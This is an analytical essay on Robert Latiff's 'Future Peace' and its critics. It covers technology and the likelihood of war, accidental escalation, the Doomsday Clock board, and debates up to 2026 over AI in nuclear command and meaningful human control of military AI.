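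Reichberg (2022), in *Risks of Weaponry Integrated with Artificial Intelligence*, points out that a war could begin in two ways. A government may choose war because remote weapons make it seem to require little sacrifice, or a technical error may draw it into a war it did not want. Better software would help prevent an accidental war but might make choosing war more attractive.

### One path from a computer intrusion to war

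In *Hitting the Books*, an excerpt from *Future Peace*, Latiff (2022) describes how an accident might unfold. One country breaks into another's computers to steal information, and its code unexpectedly disables part of the electric grid. The victim's leaders can see the damage but don't know what the intruder intended. That uncertainty supports both the advisers who demand retaliation and those who urge caution.

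When one country spies on another, the second country's leaders may mistake the spying for an attack. Waiting seems risky because satellites and computer networks are fragile, which favours whoever strikes first. If the leaders retaliate, the first country believes that it is under attack and responds in turn, and each exchange may be more severe than the last. Latiff sees the same danger in space, where a satellite that approaches another country's satellite to gather intelligence might look as if it were about to attack.

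He compares this pressure to 1914, when railways and telegraphs let governments mobilise huge armies quickly and made each afraid of moving second. The comparison supports his point about speed, but the computer example is hypothetical. A power cut also differs from a missile warning. In the 1979 false alarm, officers had minutes, but they could check their sensors to find out whether the attack was real. Leaders facing a power cut can't use sensors to learn a hacker's intention, but they can usually take time to investigate and telephone the other government. The danger therefore depends largely on whether they believe they must respond immediately.

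### Does technology make war more likely?

The early parts of the argument have the most evidence. The federal audit supports Latiff's claim about vulnerable systems, and few specialists would dispute that China and Russia have modernised their forces. The claim about overstretched troops is less certain. The endnotes to Latiff's *Future Peace* (2022) cite a 2017 Pew Research Center article whose title reports that America's active-duty presence overseas was at its smallest in decades. Special forces could still have been exhausted, as he says, but that would not show that the whole military was.

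Latiff's evidence about the public is uneven. Critics broadly accept that Americans pay little attention to their wars. But to show that poor education contributes to violence, he relies on studies from 1948 to 1958 that linked little schooling to intolerance and extreme nationalism. Those studies measured attitudes and did not examine decisions to go to war.

The final step in the argument, that all these conditions lead to more wars, is a judgment. *Existenz* published four critics' responses to the book in its spring 2022 issue, which came out in February 2024. Lucas (2022) made the most direct attack in *From Future War to Future Peace*, arguing that wars have political and economic causes, and that technology changes how destructive they are but not how often they happen. He could think of no war fought because someone had invented drones or precision weapons.

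Latiff largely conceded the point. He agreed that wars have political causes and doubted that he had explicitly claimed otherwise. But in the preface to *Future Peace* he had written that new technologies "may actually increase the chances of war". He now defended a narrower claim, that an unquestioning belief in new weapons contributes to leaders' decisions to fight, but admitted this was hard to prove. His example was Vladimir Putin, who boasted of new missiles before invading Ukraine. The war has gone far worse for Russia than it expected, which fits the theory, but nobody can show that the missiles influenced Putin's decision to invade.

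The narrower claim is the better one, and Lucas comes close to accepting it. He writes that lower casualties, combined with a volunteer army, have insulated the public from the consequences of its leaders' policies, so people are content to see a show of force replace diplomacy. If so, technology affects the political decision by changing how much the public expects to lose. Jenkins (2022) makes the same argument in economic terms in *Cheap War and What It Will Do*. American wars cost trillions of dollars, but the government borrows the money and about one per cent of the population bears the physical risk. Politicians therefore risk little by choosing war, because most voters bear little of the burden.

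In *Accidental Escalation and Future of War and Peace*, Bratton (2022) raises the difficulty that the officers he has taught over two decades rarely tell him future wars will be easy. If leaders expect hard wars, they should start fewer of them. But politicians, not officers, decide whether to go to war, and they may be more optimistic.

Lucas offers precision weapons as a counter-example. He argues that since the 1970s designers have moved towards smaller and more accurate weapons, which kill fewer soldiers and civilians. Latiff replies that accuracy does not prevent wars and may encourage governments to use force more often, though he calls that question unresolved. The 2003 Iraq war suggests that accuracy can mislead, because accurate bombs could not prevent the deaths that followed when the country collapsed. According to figures in The New York Review of Books, the American-led coalition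 lost 4,809 people, while the civilian toll may have been as high as 460,000.

Deterrence is a harder case for Latiff. Many people credit nuclear weapons with preventing a third world war, although Lucas notes that the superpowers fought through proxies instead. Latiff treats nuclear weapons as a special case, which is reasonable but means he cannot claim that every arms race leads to war.

Better sensors could also lower the risk, because early and accurate warning can show that a feared attack is not happening and gives leaders more time to check. That benefit is lost if both sides use the same technology to shorten their own response. Autonomous weapons might also calm a crisis. Reichberg cites the analyst Nathan Leys, who argues that a government could excuse a machine's incursion as a malfunction, and that a destroyed drone leaves no grieving family to demand revenge. Neither Leys nor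 Reichberg considers the matter settled.

Bratton thinks Latiff missed the best support for his argument about accidents. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan studied accidents during Cold War crises that could have led to nuclear escalation. He used the theory that disasters are likely in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody anticipated and whose processes move too fast to interrupt. Latiff replied that he had not known this work when he wrote the book. Sagan's work would have given him a mechanism and historical cases, but since none of the accidents started a war, they are evidence that the danger exists, not of how often such accidents lead to war.

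Pottinger and Turpin (2024), in *The Myth of Accidental Wars*, reject the idea of stumbling into war, opening with the historian Geoffrey Blainey's claim that no war is accidental. They argue that American efforts to avoid provoking China over Taiwan could make China's leader more optimistic about an invasion. The disagreement over whether wars can be accidental is partly about words, since a leader who retaliates for an attack that never took place has chosen war, but because of a mistake. Their warning about Taiwan is more substantial, because the United States could reduce the risk of accidental war by holding back new weapons and still make a deliberate invasion more likely.

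Reichberg also criticised Latiff for treating all military AI alike. The US Navy's Aegis missile defence, for example, uses older software that works from coded expert knowledge and has had years of testing. Systems that learn from large amounts of data are harder to predict, and most of Latiff's warnings apply only to them. Latiff accepted the point. His statements about AI in *Future Peace* reflect what he knew by 2020, and the technology and its military use have since changed. By 2024 he was describing the Pentagon's faster adoption of AI, from offices to the battlefield, and had also come to distrust large language models.

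### What he would change

In his conclusion, Latiff proposes ways to make war politically harder to start. He says the public should insist that Congress authorise the use of force whenever a president considers sending troops. Each new deployment above a certain size would need its own approval and funding, so that the government could no longer fight on borrowed money. He also wants the country to consider conscription, so that more families have a reason to oppose unnecessary wars.

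Jenkins suggested a national vote on each war, with only those who voted yes liable to serve. Latiff answered that everyone should serve, but conceded that Americans would not accept any draft unless their own country were attacked. Vietnam raises a further doubt about conscription, because the United States had a draft throughout that war and public opposition still took years to end it. Latiff cites Vietnam to argue that the burden of a war eventually becomes unbearable, but by then the war has done most of its damage.

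Bratton asks what American restraint would achieve if other powers did not follow. Latiff admits that it would not make the world peaceful, but says that other countries often copy American investment in weapons and might also copy American restraint. He wants arms control talks on cyber and autonomous weapons and an update to the 1967 Outer Space Treaty. Reichberg supports talks about safety, since every government wants to avoid harming its own people by accident, but thinks Russia is very unlikely to join.

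Khan thought the proposals lacked detail on how governments could slow an arms race or regain control of automated systems. Latiff was more specific in his reply to the *Existenz* critics. He rejected a ban on AI in weapons as neither feasible nor advisable, and said such weapons had a role under proper command. This position is in tension with his 2013 argument that letting a machine decide to kill reduces people to things.

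He wanted binding rules for research, testing and use instead. The Pentagon had published principles, he wrote, but contractors do most of its research, and a principle means nothing to them unless it is in the contract. Lucas and Reichberg also called for rigorous testing. Unlike conscription or a treaty, new contract terms would not require the agreement of voters or another government.

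## The Doomsday Clock and AI in nuclear command, 2019 to 2026

In October 2019, while he was writing *Future Peace*, Latiff joined the Science and Security Board, the group at the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that sets the Doomsday Clock each year. The post put him among specialists debating the use of AI in nuclear command and control, the people, sensors, communications and procedures used to detect a nuclear attack and to order or withhold the use of nuclear weapons. He knew the field from commanding a nuclear weapons unit and the Cheyenne Mountain warning centre.

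### The Clock and the board

Albert Einstein, J. Robert Oppenheimer and University of Chicago scientists who had helped build the first atomic weapons founded the Bulletin in 1945. It introduced the Clock two years later, with midnight standing for global catastrophe. The editor, Eugene Rabinowitch, set the time after talking to scientists and officials in many countries. A board took over when he died in 1973. Its members meet twice a year to discuss world events, and they consult a Board of Sponsors that included eight Nobel laureates in 2026. They also advise the editors and represent the Bulletin in public, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Science and Security Board*.

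The time on the Clock is a judgement the board reaches by discussion, and no measurement could show that 85 seconds is right and 95 wrong. The time also combines nuclear danger with climate change, biological threats and disruptive technology, so you cannot tell from a change how much the board worries about any one of them.

Latiff joined the board on 16 October 2019, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Welcoming new board members* (2019), so he is not listed as a member in the January 2019 statement. The board had moved the Clock to two minutes to midnight in January 2018, the closest since 1953, and left it there in 2019. In January 2020, three months after Latiff joined, it moved the Clock to 100 seconds to midnight. The board cited nuclear war and climate change, and warned that disinformation spread by computer was weakening society's ability to respond to either.

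The Clock stayed at 100 seconds to midnight until January 2023, when the board moved it to 90, largely because of the war in Ukraine. It moved to 89 seconds in January 2025 and to 85 on 27 January 2026, the closest to midnight it has ever been. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *2026 Doomsday Clock Statement* (2026) includes Latiff's biography, which shows that he was still a member then. It lists seventeen people, including Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who studies AI. The members publish a joint statement, so outsiders cannot tell which wording or clock setting he argued for. The University of Colorado lists him as a speaker on science and technology at its 2026 Conference on World Affairs.

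AI was one of many reasons for the 2026 setting. The board mainly blamed the United States, Russia and China for becoming more aggressive and nationalistic. It also pointed to the imminent end of New START, the last major treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, and to governments' retreat from climate policy.

In *Disruptive technologies* (2026), a separate part of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' statement, the board considered military AI relatively harmless in logistics and planning but worried about its use in command and control, above all of nuclear weapons. The head of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for the country's nuclear forces, had promised that a human would always make the final decision, and had also said that AI could conceivably become part of the systems that support it. The board warned that relying too heavily on "black-box systems",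 whose workings people cannot inspect, could be seriously dangerous even with a human in the loop. It urged the United States, Russia and China to discuss guidelines.

### Latiff's remarks in Chicago

In July 2025 Nobel laureates met nuclear specialists at the University of Chicago to discuss how to prevent nuclear war. A reporter who covered the meeting for WIRED interviewed about a dozen people there. He wrote in Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?* that they thought combining AI with nuclear weapons was inevitable and had probably already begun.

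Latiff was one of them, and he told WIRED that AI would spread into everything, as electricity had. In a weak sense it already has. The Stanford researcher Herb Lin, who served with Latiff on the Science and Security Board, points out that nuclear staff almost certainly write reports on software that suggests the next word. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, calls this use entirely uncontroversial. The comparison with electricity is less helpful in deciding where to keep AI out, because engineers can trace an electrical fault, while even the designers of an advanced AI system usually cannot explain how it reached a particular conclusion.

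Latiff also worried that AI might reinforce confirmation bias, people's tendency to favour information that fits what they already believe. Lin and the retired Air Force lieutenant general Jack Shanahan stress automation bias, which is undue trust in what a computer reports. Showing a leader the raw sensor data helps if the leader trusts the computer too much. But a leader who already expects an attack may find support for that belief in the raw data too, and so needs an adviser who is willing to disagree.

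His third concern was that a person might be nominally in control of a system without having meaningful control of it.

### Answering for a machine's advice

Latiff connects control with accountability because he believes a commander must be answerable for deaths, and a machine cannot be. Investigators can question an officer about an order and a court can convict the officer, but punishing software would achieve nothing. He had worked under a strict version of this principle as a custodian of nuclear warheads in Germany.

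Defenders of military AI can reply that they do not intend to replace the commander. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told a Senate subcommittee in March 2025 that AI would "remain subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans". A president who relied on a machine's advice to order a nuclear strike would be as responsible as one who had relied on a general's. Commanders have always acted on reports they could not check themselves, and people still hold them responsible.

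The reply is right about formal responsibility. Latiff's accountability argument rules out a machine that launches weapons on its own, but not one that only gives advice. He needs his point about meaningful control to object to a machine that advises.

Lin illustrates why with an example in which AI handles every step from the satellite and radar data to a confident recommendation, and the national leader then decides. A human is in the loop, but has only the information the system provides. The leader would be answerable for the order but could explain it only by saying that the computer had recommended it. A general's advice is different because the leader can ask the general the reasons for it, and the general is also answerable for it.

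Accountability also has a limit specific to nuclear war, because after a large exchange there might be no court or electorate left to enforce it. It helps mostly before a decision is made, since leaders who expect to answer for the decision have a reason to question the advice they receive. They still need the time and evidence to do so.

### Where AI could enter nuclear command

Few people dispute that humans should make the launch decision itself. Lin knows of no serious proposal to entrust it to a computer, and in November 2024 President Biden and China's President Xi reached a non-binding agreement that humans should keep control of it. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, writes that an early draft of an American-led declaration on military AI included a commitment to human control over nuclear weapons, but the published version does not mention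 them.

Jon Wolfsthal, director of global risk at the Federation of American Scientists and another member of the Science and Security Board, shares Latiff's concern about AI's role in decisions that people still formally make. He told WIRED that he worried less about a rogue AI than about automation that an adversary could exploit or that produces recommendations people are not equipped to understand.

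Warning is the nuclear command function Latiff knows best, and Lin uses the false alarm at Cheyenne Mountain in November 1979 to show how AI could fail at it. Lin attributes the alarm to a training tape loaded into a live computer. Because a realistic tape supplies all the signals of a real attack, he thinks an AI that combined the warning data would almost certainly have classified the signals as a real attack. But an AI with its own connection to the satellites and radars might have found no sign of an attack, just as the officers on duty found none. A separate connection to the sensors therefore protects against this kind of error whether a person or a program uses it, although a person can also consider whether an attack makes political sense.

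Lin is more open than Latiff to the benefits of AI. It could predict when missile parts will fail, plan a cruise missile's route before a conflict or help to resolve contradictory warning signals. He considers a use less risky if mistakes would do little harm, people have time to review the output, there are clear ways to judge it, and operators can isolate the system when it fails. These tests are more useful than a general warning about AI because an official can apply them to a particular proposal. Predictive maintenance would pass most of them, but a program used to advise a president on whether missiles were on their way would fail at least the first two.

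Lin also argues that the danger depends on the type of weapon. Missiles in silos are vulnerable to a first strike, so a government may plan to launch them on warning, before the enemy's warheads arrive. Getting rid of these missiles would reduce the danger from a false alarm, with or without AI. Lin does not say whether the United States should do so. His point qualifies Latiff's emphasis on fast machines, because some of the time pressure comes from decisions governments made long ago about weapons.

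Shanahan ran Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that first used AI to analyse drone footage, and does not oppose military AI. But he worries about its use in systems further from the launch order, because nuclear decisions draw on far more than the official nuclear systems, of which the Air Force alone has over a hundred. An error in an intelligence program could pass through other systems to a president whose advisers did not know that AI had been involved, and keeping a human at the end of the process would not correct it.

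This is the same worry as Latiff's about electricity, but Shanahan proposes practical steps. He wants officials to trace how AI in ordinary military systems might influence nuclear decisions, and to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. He admits that nobody may have time to ask such questions in a real crisis, so the studies have to be done before one.

Shanahan also wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear communications or formal decision-making. Yet he quoted Cotton's testimony that Strategic Command "will use AI/ML to enable and accelerate decision-making". The statements are hard to reconcile unless Cotton meant decisions outside the formal nuclear process.

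These specialists disagree more about international agreements. Latiff wants arms control talks on autonomous weapons, and the board he sits on has called for guidelines on nuclear command. Lin doubts that governments could verify any limit on military AI. Satellites can count missile silos, but inspectors cannot tell what a computer does without seeing the code it is running, and a government could easily disguise its purpose. His objection applies to treaties that each side must be able to police. Guidelines could still be worthwhile where a government has its own reasons to follow them, as with precautions against false alarms. Lin served on the board from 2016 to 2025 and returned in June 2026, so he was not a member when it issued the January 2026 statement, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Jeffrey Lewis and Herbert Lin join the Bulletin’s Science and Security Board*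 (2026).

### Kendall's case for machines in combat

Frank Kendall, Air Force secretary under President Biden, thinks machines should take over from people in some kinds of combat. At a Mitchell Institute roundtable on 16 July 2026, he said that machines can sometimes outperform human operators (Stassis, 2026, *‘Let the AI do it’*). Earlier that month, he had warned that the spread of autonomy threatened America's long-standing military dominance (Brest, 2026, *Former Air Force secretary dives into the future of war*).

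If a machine flies and shoots better than a pilot, insisting on the pilot could lead to more deaths on the pilot's own side. Latiff would have rejected that argument in 2013, when he wrote his article with McCloskey, but he later accepted AI weapons under proper command, a position compatible with some of what Kendall wants. The commander who sends out an autonomous aircraft can still be answerable for it, provided the commander can predict what it will do.

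Kendall expects simulations and exercises to build operators' trust in the Air Force's new uncrewed combat aircraft (Stassis, 2026, *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*). This is reasonable for air combat, which crews can rehearse many times and score, but not for nuclear command. Shanahan considers exercises and war games essential there but insufficient, because no current simulation captures the whole system in a real crisis. Nobody can show that a machine is better than a president at deciding whether to start a nuclear war, because there is no record of such decisions to compare it with.

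### The dispute in Washington

By 2026 the argument about human control had moved from hypothetical weapons to software in use. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in Operation Epic Fury, the American operation against Iran. Central Command used Claude through the Maven Smart System, a platform made by the software company Palantir.

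On 16 September the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body in the House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. The five witnesses came from human rights groups, research institutes and a university (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, 2026). Latiff was not among them, but Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, made an argument close to his. She said that an approval button "alone does not demonstrate" control. She cited Ukraine, where AI had cut some decisions from hours to minutes, and doubted that a person supervising several systems could spot a wrong recommendation in time (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026).

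The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons offers little help with this problem because it covers weapons, while much of the testimony concerned software that recommends targets to a person who then orders the strike. The Pentagon also has a strong incentive to shorten the time for review. Its 2023 AI strategy listed "fast, precise and resilient kill chains" among its aims, and in 2026 the Pentagon set out to become an "AI-first" force.

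Members of Congress have proposed rules, but they have not settled what a human must be able to do. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that emphasises human judgment and ultimate human responsibility, and also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI (Liang, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). A House bill introduced in July would go further. Its sponsors say it would stop AI-enabled weapons from carrying out intentionally lethal strikes without "meaningful human oversight or a human decision-maker in the loop" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Legislation Requiring Human Control Over Autonomous Weapons*, 2026).

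The word "or" could weaken that rule considerably. If a decision-maker in the loop is enough, an officer who approves every recommendation within seconds would satisfy the rule. Latiff's idea of control would require more, including evidence from outside the system and enough time to reject its advice. Congress still needs to find out whether American officers have either. In November, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026) set out in *Questions for Congress* what legislators should ask the Pentagon about its use of AI in targeting and its protections for civilians.
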